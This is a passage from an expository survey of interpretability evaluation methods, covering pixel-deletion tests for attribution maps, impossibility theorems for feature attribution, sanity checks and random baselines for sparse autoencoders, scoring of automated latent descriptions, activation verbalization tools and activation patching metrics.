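1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and repeat this five times.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of networks trained after random deletion, and after deletion of the pixels picked out by an edge detector.

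Deleting the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest should lower accuracy more than deleting pixels at random. On three collections of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random deletion, however many pixels were deleted. Averaging the maps from several noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad) didn't help. Squaring the scores before averaging them, or taking their variance instead, did far better than random deletion.

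ROAR has the kind of controls that the analogy test lacked. But it tests a new network, so it measures how much information about the label remains in the images, and the original network may have used different information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the deleted pixels were informative to the original network.

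They checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the twelve uninformative features first, and deleted features in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they had deleted 75% of the features and reached the informative ones. They took this as proof that retraining is necessary, because deletion alone had made the worst ranking look good.

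However, all 16 features also shared a large random disturbance. A simpler invented case shows why that matters. Let z be the quantity that determines the label and η the disturbance, and suppose that

x₁ = 2z + η, x₂ = z + η, x₃ = η

with a little separate noise in each. The best linear model uses x₁ − x₃, which cancels the disturbance and leaves 2z. The third feature carries no information about the label by itself, yet the model depends on it completely. If a researcher deletes x₃, the model fails. A retrained model switches to x₁ − x₂ and does nearly as well. Retraining therefore gives x₃ almost no importance, which is right about the data and wrong about the original model. The same thing generally happens in Hooker and colleagues' data, because a least-squares model gives weight to uninformative features that help it cancel the disturbance.

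Deleting features without retraining tests the original model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Retraining makes such inputs familiar but changes the model being tested. The analogy test avoids this problem because it searches the embedding without altering it.

### What the shape of the hole gives away

Deletion can also leave information behind. If a map picks out a bird exactly, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the outline. The network's accuracy then stays high, so the map gets a poor score even though it was correct. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) showed that this leak significantly affects the scores of popular methods. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) blacked out or greyed out whole objects. When the object had a distinctive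 shape, such as sunglasses or an obelisk, classifiers lost much less accuracy than they did with a masking method that reveals less of the outline.

The 2022 evaluation paper introduced a variant called ROAD, which fills the holes in a way meant to hide the mask. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a different bias that ROAD doesn't remove. They compared two kinds of random deletion on the bird photographs. One deleted scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle of the same total area. Neither used any information about a model, but the retrained networks' accuracy was very different:

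| Share of pixels deleted | Scattered pixels (%) | One rectangle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can work out a missing pixel from those around it. It can't do that when the whole neighbourhood is missing, so maps that score compact regions highly have an advantage over speckled ones.

Song and colleagues confirmed this by blurring attribution maps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. It still improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, although many improvements were small. Across the unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels deleted.

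They also prove that an attribution map can improve its score by losing all its information about the model. Suppose an input consists of two coin flips and the label is the first flip. The map highlights the first flip for half of the models and the second for the other half, so deleting the highlighted flip removes the information about the label half the time. If the map is changed to highlight the first flip for every model, it no longer carries any information about the model, but deletion now removes the information about the label every time.

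This casts some doubt on Hooker and colleagues' two successful methods. They had noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, so some of the two methods' lead could come from the shape of the deleted area. A control that deleted random regions of the same shape and size would show how much of the lead comes from shape, just as shuffled word pairs served as a control for offsets. The same control would help in judging *Spectral Integrated Gradients*, which got the best overall ROAD score on all three classifiers it tested.

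### Deletion tests on language models

Deletion is also a standard test for language models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence from the prompt through the model's intermediate text to its answer. On two sets of questions, this method beat the simpler versions of five attribution methods in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The paper concludes that the method better captures the models' causal reasoning. But every comparison relied on altering the prompt, so any bias in that procedure could affect all 40.

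One such bias comes from the scale of the scores. Some tests keep each part of a prompt with a probability that depends on its attribution score. Two methods may rank the words identically, but with average scores of 0.2 and 0.8. If the test uses these scores directly as probabilities, it keeps four times as much of the prompt for the second method, which then looks better at finding sufficient evidence. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes this advantage by rescaling the scores so that the expected amount kept is the same for every method.

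A language model may also be able to do without the deleted text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) tried to identify which sentences in a prompt led to a given sentence in the output. When it removed prompt sentences, models could still write plausible text from memory. A small change in the output is therefore weak evidence that the removed sentences had no influence, since the model may have used them when they were there.

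In the same study, word-matching methods did better when the score was the cosine similarity between texts, because the sentences they chose shared words with the output. These methods need no information about how the model produced its answer. This similarity confound is closer to the one in word-analogy tests than the centre blob is.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid the problem of unnatural inputs by changing how models are trained. It sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effect of altering the input, and the model's training must have included inputs altered in the same way. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe only tiny changes, and ordinary deletion fails the second. The paper's model is trained on partly masked text, so inputs with deleted words resemble its training data. Unlike ROAR,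 this approach tests the same model that produced the attribution. But it doesn't help with existing models, and a model trained on masked text may rely on different words from one trained normally.

### Tasks with a known answer

The most direct test uses a task in which only one part of the input can matter. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, which they could not have done without using the right object. In their example maps, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation each highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

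Yona and Greenfeld also placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label. Both methods highlighted the espresso. The network was right only about 77% of the time, so it is less certain what it relied on in any one image. They judged the maps by eye, which is risky in general but safer when the right region is known in advance. The test shows that a method can choose between two separate objects, but it shows little about which parts of the espresso mattered. Success on an easy planted task also may not carry over to other tasks, an objection people raised about easy analogies too.

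### What the impossibility results rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that some methods can't reliably answer some common questions about how a model behaves near a given input. Examples include whether a higher income would raise a particular applicant's chance of getting a loan, and whether the watermark on a particular X-ray affects the diagnosis at all.

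Their results apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

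They also make two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. The second is that the set of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and follow a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition.

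Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the rule has to distinguish models in which income raises the output from models in which income lowers it. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule recognises a model in which income lowers the output, and specificity is the probability that it recognises one in which income raises the output. Each is calculated for the model of that kind on which the rule does worst. A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

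The three invented models at the start of this section show why. At x = 3, one is flat, one is rising and one is falling, but all three have the value 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Because each model has only one feature, a complete method must give that feature a score of 1 in all three. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem extends to models with many features. Whatever a model does near the input, changing its behaviour far from the input can give the feature any score.

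A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. Researchers do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that used Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, and took values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether attribution fails on the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution had predicted the result. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images. The image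 result is the least surprising, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually read saliency maps by region.

The theorem also leaves a good deal possible. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which these methods give the right answer. Gradients correctly identify whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. And anyone who can run the model can answer the original question directly, by changing the feature and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many trials this takes. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, then n random trials within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

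1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never give a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials detect the effect at least 92% of the time. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and for ten features it is roughly 20,000.

The theorem doesn't directly cover features with only two values, such as whether a word is present or absent, but a result on language models fits the same pattern. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP and integrated gradients to score 116 latents from sparse autoencoders, then changed the latents and measured the effect on the output. In the linear version of the experiment, the scores' ranking of the latents by importance had a correlation of 0.26 with the measured effects. The scores' correlation with the direction of the effect, up or down, was −0.05, indistinguishable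 from zero. The weights of a linear probe predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

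## Do sparse autoencoder features and their written explanations beat simple baselines?

Trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually beat SAEs with random parts, but often by only a few points, and they rarely beat an ordinary probe. Written explanations of their latents, or dictionary entries, can score about as well on a random network as on a trained one. Researchers hope each latent stands for one concept the model uses, but nobody has a list of those concepts, so they judge SAEs by indirect scores. As with the analogy test, a high score may have causes other than the claimed structure.

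### Artificial data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues began with artificial data, where they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them. Then they trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time to match the data. The designs differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. For example, TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for every input, while BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a whole batch of inputs.

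When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none. BatchTopK reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the true direction for only 3 of the 3,200 features. Yet all three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some features far more common than others, as in real models. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

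This second result is less damaging to SAEs than it looks, because the features differ so much in frequency. The most common appear in about 6% of the activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000, so the top 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all the activity. An SAE that finds only those can reproduce much of the variance, and it has few examples of the rest to learn from. But rarity doesn't explain the failures in the first experiment, where every feature appeared in one of every 160 activations and three designs still reproduced most of the variance with the wrong dictionary.

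### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues had no answer key, so they built three baselines by restricting what an SAE can learn:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary's directions stay at their random starting values, and the SAE learns only when to use each one.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
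- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which inputs activate a latent stay random, and the SAE learns the directions and the activation threshold.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time. Besides explained variance, they used three scores, including interpretability and sparse probing. Interpretability measures how well a language model can predict, from a written description, which texts activate a latent. Sparse probing measures how accurately the best one or five latents predict a concept such as a person's profession.

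The third score, causal editing, comes from a test called RAVEL. The test takes a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The choice of which latents to replace is learned from examples. A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for which language people speak in Paris as French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

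Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The full results for BatchTopK, averaged over three random seeds, are more mixed:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
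| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but fell behind on probing. Both fully frozen versions also reproduced the activations much less well. With JumpReLU, they explained about 0.6 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, in a test where guessing gets 0.5.

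An edit that did nothing would average 0.5 on the editing test, because it would fail to change the target fact but preserve all the others. The frozen decoder's score of 0.554 is therefore close to that of no edit. On layer 19 of the same model and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every SAE, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. These similar scores are little evidence that random parts edit as well as learned ones, because none of the SAEs may have been editing much.

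### How much a soft-frozen SAE can learn

A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the random start, but it allows a turn of about 37 degrees. A direction at that limit has the form

new direction = 0.8 × random start + 0.6 × any perpendicular direction

where both directions on the right have length one. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 either way. A soft-frozen latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with nearly any feature, which is almost thirty times the typical chance value.

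Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and they conclude that this baseline can't find real features. The calculation rules out an exact match, but a latent can respond to a feature or help edit it without matching it exactly.

Their own check with tighter limits also suggests that the movement matters. When each direction had to stay within about 18 degrees of its starting point (a minimum cosine of 0.95), the soft-frozen SAE still explained 0.691 of the variance and scored 0.681 on editing. With directions that started the same way but couldn't move, the figures were 0.430 and 0.562. Letting the directions move slightly therefore improved both scores a lot, but it didn't improve one-latent probing, where the fixed directions scored 0.669 and the slightly movable ones 0.637.

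The probing result is therefore the strongest part of the case. An SAE with untrained decoder directions scores within three points of a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance. But the SAE with the frozen decoder still learns which inputs activate each latent, and one-latent probing depends on those activations. The SAE with the frozen encoder, whose activation patterns are random, trails by eight points. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a verdict against SAEs. The results support that narrower conclusion better than the claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs.

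### Can the scores tell SAEs apart?

A gap of three points means little if the same SAE can score three points differently on a second run. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this by running the standard tests five times on one fixed SAE from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest difference that a single run of each SAE can reliably show is

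2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

These thresholds can be set beside the trained BatchTopK SAE's lead over whichever baseline came closest:

| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Lead of the trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| Interpretability | 0.016 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The comparison is rough, because Chanin used a different SAE and the threshold covers only the noise from rerunning the test, not the additional noise from training an SAE with a new seed. Even so, the trained SAE's lead falls below the threshold only on one-latent probing, the noisiest of the three measures. With five latents, the lead is over four times the threshold.

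Korznikov and colleagues also tested for significance across designs, layers and models. Trained SAEs did significantly better than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison had only three seeds per SAE, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features, some of which could appear only together with others, and compared each SAE's test scores with how closely its directions matched the true ones. Scores from probing for single features with one latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with that match, so they do track quality. But with 16 latents, the test was too easy to separate SAEs of quite different quality, since nearly every trained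 SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 while the average cosine with the matched true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Two other standard tests did worse. Spurious correlation removal measures whether deleting chosen latents removes a bias from a probe. It ranked an SAE built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting latents damages the probe for one concept more than the probes for related concepts. On real activations, both scores fell during training when the tests deleted 500 latents, as if training made the SAE worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

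The tests are least reliable for the comparisons researchers most often want to make. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven measures showed differences between variants that clearly exceeded the noise from seeds and training checkpoints, and four of those seven measured how well the SAE reconstructed activations. On several others, including one-latent probing, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who trained each variant once would have chosen one largely by luck, much as the choice of GloVe vector size depended on whether the analogy test excluded the input words.

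Reconstruction is more stable, but it doesn't guarantee that two runs find the same dictionary. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compared the similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds with the similarity between random dictionaries. When limited compute restricted training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between trained dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random level.

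### SAE latents against ordinary probes

If latents correspond to concepts, they should make concepts easier to detect, especially from few examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. As baselines, they trained five kinds of probe directly on Gemma-2-9B's activations.

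To compare SAE probes fairly with other methods, the researchers simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then measures it on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. SAE probes didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes also did worse when some training labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data.

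An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could have produced it. In their tests, SAE probes that used only the last token of each text beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value across the whole text, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. After the researchers added an ordinary probe that learned which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%.

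Latents did reveal some flaws in the datasets. One latent separated human writing from ChatGPT's with a score of 0.82 (0.5 is chance), but it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text. It also responded most to punctuation.

These results count against SAEs as classifiers, but an SAE, unlike an ordinary probe, doesn't need labelled examples of a concept somebody has already thought of. Researchers can browse its latents for concepts they didn't expect. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. The evidence is disputed for steering, where researchers change a model's output by adding a direction to its activations. Chanin cites a finding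 by Wu and colleagues that prompting and simple differences of averages beat SAEs, while *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply arguing that SAEs can outperform such baselines.

### Scoring a written description

An SAE has far too many latents for people to describe by hand, so language models do most of the work. Korznikov and colleagues followed a common procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 texts that activate the latent most strongly.
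2. Ask a language model to write a short description of what they share.
3. Give a second model the description and 100 new texts, 50 that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't.
4. Score the description by how many of the 100 texts the second model classifies correctly.

A description can score well by separating the latent's texts from random ones, even if it doesn't describe anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored descriptions similarly, except that the second model judged whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent.

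Trained and random models had similar scores in many settings, and in the largest model the scores overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found a clear difference. Heap and colleagues also tried a control that replaced each word's input vector with new random noise every time the word occurred, and its scores were near chance. A random network can therefore produce latents that are easy to describe, as long as each word always has the same input vector.

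The latents themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the latent's total activation in its top texts. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layles, while in random models it tended to stay low. Many latents in a random network are therefore in effect detectors of a single word, which are easy to describe correctly. They earn as much credit in the description score as a latent for an abstract idea, just as embeddings earned most of their points on the Google set from easy relations.

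*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts this among the field's false discoveries. Heap and colleagues are more cautious, saying SAEs may still capture learned features that the average score does not distinguish. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring procedure.

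### Why random texts are easy negatives

One weakness of the procedure is the choice of texts that don't activate the latent. Suppose a latent fires only on dogs, but its description is "animals". All 50 activating texts mention an animal, so the second model classifies them correctly. If one in 100 of the non-activating texts mentions an animal, the model makes an average of 0.5 mistakes on 50 of them, so the wrong description scores 99.5%.

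The description would do much worse on ordinary text. Suppose that among 100,000 texts, 1,000 mention animals and 100 of those mention dogs. The description predicts that the feature will activate on all 1,000, but it activates only on the 100 that mention dogs. The scoring procedure hides these errors because it rarely includes texts about cats and horses. Excluding the input words from the analogy test similarly removed b, the strongest wrong answer.

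The same thing can happen with real latents. Kantamneni and colleagues found one whose description was "mentions of living rooms". It scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but only 0.64 after they translated the sentences into French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Testing on random English texts would never show that the description was too broad. Another latent identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989, but its description was plainly wrong: "names of researchers and scientific authors".

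Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined 18 ways of scoring descriptions. They illustrate the problem with a neuron that fires on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the activating pictures that fit the description, and precision is the share of the fitting pictures that activate the neuron. Overlap is the number of pictures that do both, divided by the number that do either:

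| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, recall gives "animal" the same score as "pet", and precision does the same for "dog". Only overlap scores the right description above both. The very common check of asking people whether a neuron's top pictures fit its description measures only recall.

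Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. They started from the right description of a neuron and removed half of its labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. Then they started again and added random labels until there were twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound score should fall both times. The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which it did:

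| Score | Labels removed (%) | Labels added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 |
| Correlation, half top inputs and half random | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |

Five scores passed: F1 (which combines precision and recall), overlap, cosine similarity, ordinary correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve. The other 13 failed or gave unclear results. Most failures involved rare concepts, where a description can be twice as broad as it should be and still be right about nearly all inputs. That is a serious problem for SAEs, whose latents are designed to fire rarely.

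The two correlation rows use the same formula and differ only in the sample. Oikarinen and colleagues also ran a separate test on neurons whose function they already knew, measuring how well each score ranked right descriptions above wrong ones. Ordinary correlation got 0.88 out of 1, the best result, and the version with extra top inputs got 0.66.

Korznikov and colleagues' procedure has the same weakness. Accuracy on a sample split evenly between activating and non-activating texts is equivalent to balanced accuracy, which often didn't fall when a description became too broad. The scores of 0.87 and 0.90 may therefore be close partly because the test gives high scores to broad descriptions of any latent. Repeating the comparison with non-activating texts that resemble the activating ones would show whether trained SAEs have a larger lead than the current test can detect. Oikarinen and colleagues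 point out that passing the two label tests isn't enough either. Heap's single-word latents could have perfectly accurate descriptions and still reflect nothing that the network learned.

### Turning activations into text

Newer tools use a language model to translate activations directly into words, without a dictionary of features. A researcher runs a text through the target model, inserts the resulting activations into a second model, often a copy of the first, and asks that model a question about them. Patchscopes does this without extra training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the second model to answer questions about activations.

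The answers can be fluent and correct without revealing anything about the target model. If the text mentions the United States and the question is which currency the country uses, any competent model can answer "dollar" from the text alone. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, therefore compared these tools with the same model given only the text and the question. On six kinds of factual question that earlier work had used as a benchmark, the average accuracy was:

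| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes lost even though it gave one answer for each layer where the researchers inserted the activation, and got a point if any of those answers was right. LIT did significantly better on some questions, such as athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76 for Llama), but lost on others.

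Li and colleagues also tested whether activations contain enough of the original text to explain LIT's success. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy averaged 0.64 accuracy across the six kinds of question, the same as LIT. A tool could therefore match LIT's accuracy by recovering the input text and answering from its own knowledge.

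The benchmark can't rule this out because the two models have the same knowledge. Li and colleagues built another task in which the second model had knowledge that the target lacked. The second model often answered from its own knowledge, as if the answers came from the target's activations. Pairing different models is also difficult because one may interpret the other's activations poorly. When LIT used Ministral to interpret Llama's activations, accuracy was between 0 and 0.20, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 when Llama interpreted its own.

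A tie with the text-only model shows that these questions can be answered without access to activations, but the tools may still help with other questions. They matter most when the text doesn't give the answer, such as whether a model privately believes something other than what it writes. To show what reading activations adds there, researchers would need cases where such a tool disagrees with one that reads only the model's inputs and outputs, and where someone can establish which is right.

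## Do intervention experiments escape these faults?

Intervention experiments only partly escape these faults. An intervention can show that a model's output depends on something in its activations, which a probe can't show. But researchers still choose which outputs to compare, which prompts to test and how widely to search the model, and these choices can raise the score much as they did in the analogy test.

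### Patching, with two names

A good language model completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In 2023 Wang and colleagues traced this skill in GPT-2 small to a set of attention heads. Activation patching, a standard tool for such work, takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the sentence and store its activations.
2. Run it on an altered sentence, "When Mary and John went for a walk, Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is "John".
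3. Run the altered sentence again, but replace the output of one attention head with its stored output from the first run.

If the third run moves the answer back towards "Mary", that head affects the choice of name. To measure the movement, researchers often use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every token before turning them into probabilities. The gap is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and

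patching score = (patched gap − altered gap) / (original gap − altered gap)

A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference.

An interchange intervention makes the same kind of swap to test a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule for the two-name task that checks whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then outputs the other name. In the sentence about Mary and John, the giver is the second person. In "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Anna gave a book to", the giver is the first. Copying the result of the check from Anna's sentence into John's should make the rule output "John". The experimenter makes the matching swap in the network and sees whether it also outputs "John". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such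 swaps in which the network and the rule give the same output.

The result of the check may be spread over many neurons, so a method called distributed alignment search (DAS) learns where to make the swap. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes each swap as rotating the activations of both sentences, exchanging part of them and rotating them back.

Intervention experiments have an advantage over probes because they test whether a model uses the information in its activations. A probe could read nesting depth from one model, but only an intervention revealed that the model didn't need it to match brackets. Interventions can also find parts that work against the right answer, such as two heads in GPT-2 small that push the model away from the correct name. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored a small group of heads that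 influence which name later heads copy. This fully recovered the model's preference for the right name, with a patching score of 1.04, an effect that reading activations alone could not have shown.

### When only two answers count

Input-word exclusion removed three candidates from the analogy test. A score based on the gap between "Mary" and "John" ignores every token except those two. It can therefore rise while the model's actual output is some third token, as in this invented example:

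| Run (invented logits) | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 12 | 11 | Mary |
| Altered | 12 | 15 | 11 | John |
| Patched | 9 | 7 | 11 | the |

The gap goes from −3 to 2, so the patching score is 5/6, or 0.83. But the model now answers "the", and the gap rose only because the patch lowered the logit for "John" more than it lowered the logit for "Mary".

Zhang and Nanda nevertheless recommend this score because subtracting one logit from the other cancels the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names. Such a head helps the model produce a name but doesn't help it choose between Mary and John. Comparing only these two names is legitimate when the claim is about that choice. If the claim is that a component restores the model's behaviour, researchers should also report how often the right name ranks first in the whole vocabulary.

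Using the probability of the right name instead takes the other tokens into account again, but it can miss harmful heads when that probability is already low. In Zhang and Nanda's altered sentences, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which meant a harmful head had to lower the probability by at least 0.027. One of the two harmful heads lowered it by 0.022, so this measure missed it, although the logit gap detected it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005 and this measure missed both heads.

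The choice of measure also affects where a model seems to recall facts. For prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL at different tokens of the subject's name. When they swapped the subject for a similar one, the last token's total effect was 4.33 times that of the middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit gap. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token looked more important by probability but less important by logit gap. They also consider a third measure reasonable, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for all tokens.

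Interchange interventions on the two-name task often have the same restriction. In Sutter and colleagues' version, only the two names in the sentence count as answers, so guessing scores about 50%. The restriction also hides swaps that carry over a name instead of the giver's position. If a swap from Anna's sentence made the network answer "Tom", accuracy measured without the restriction would count that as a failure, but the restricted test would miss it because "Tom" isn't an allowed answer.

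### Multiple choice and open-ended steering

Many studies of steering (adding a direction to a model's activations) measure its effect on multiple-choice questions where, for example, only answer A flatters the user. They count how often the model chooses each letter or measure the gap between the letters' logits. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) says this format is convenient for isolating the effects of steering but differs from real use, where the effect has to last for a whole response.

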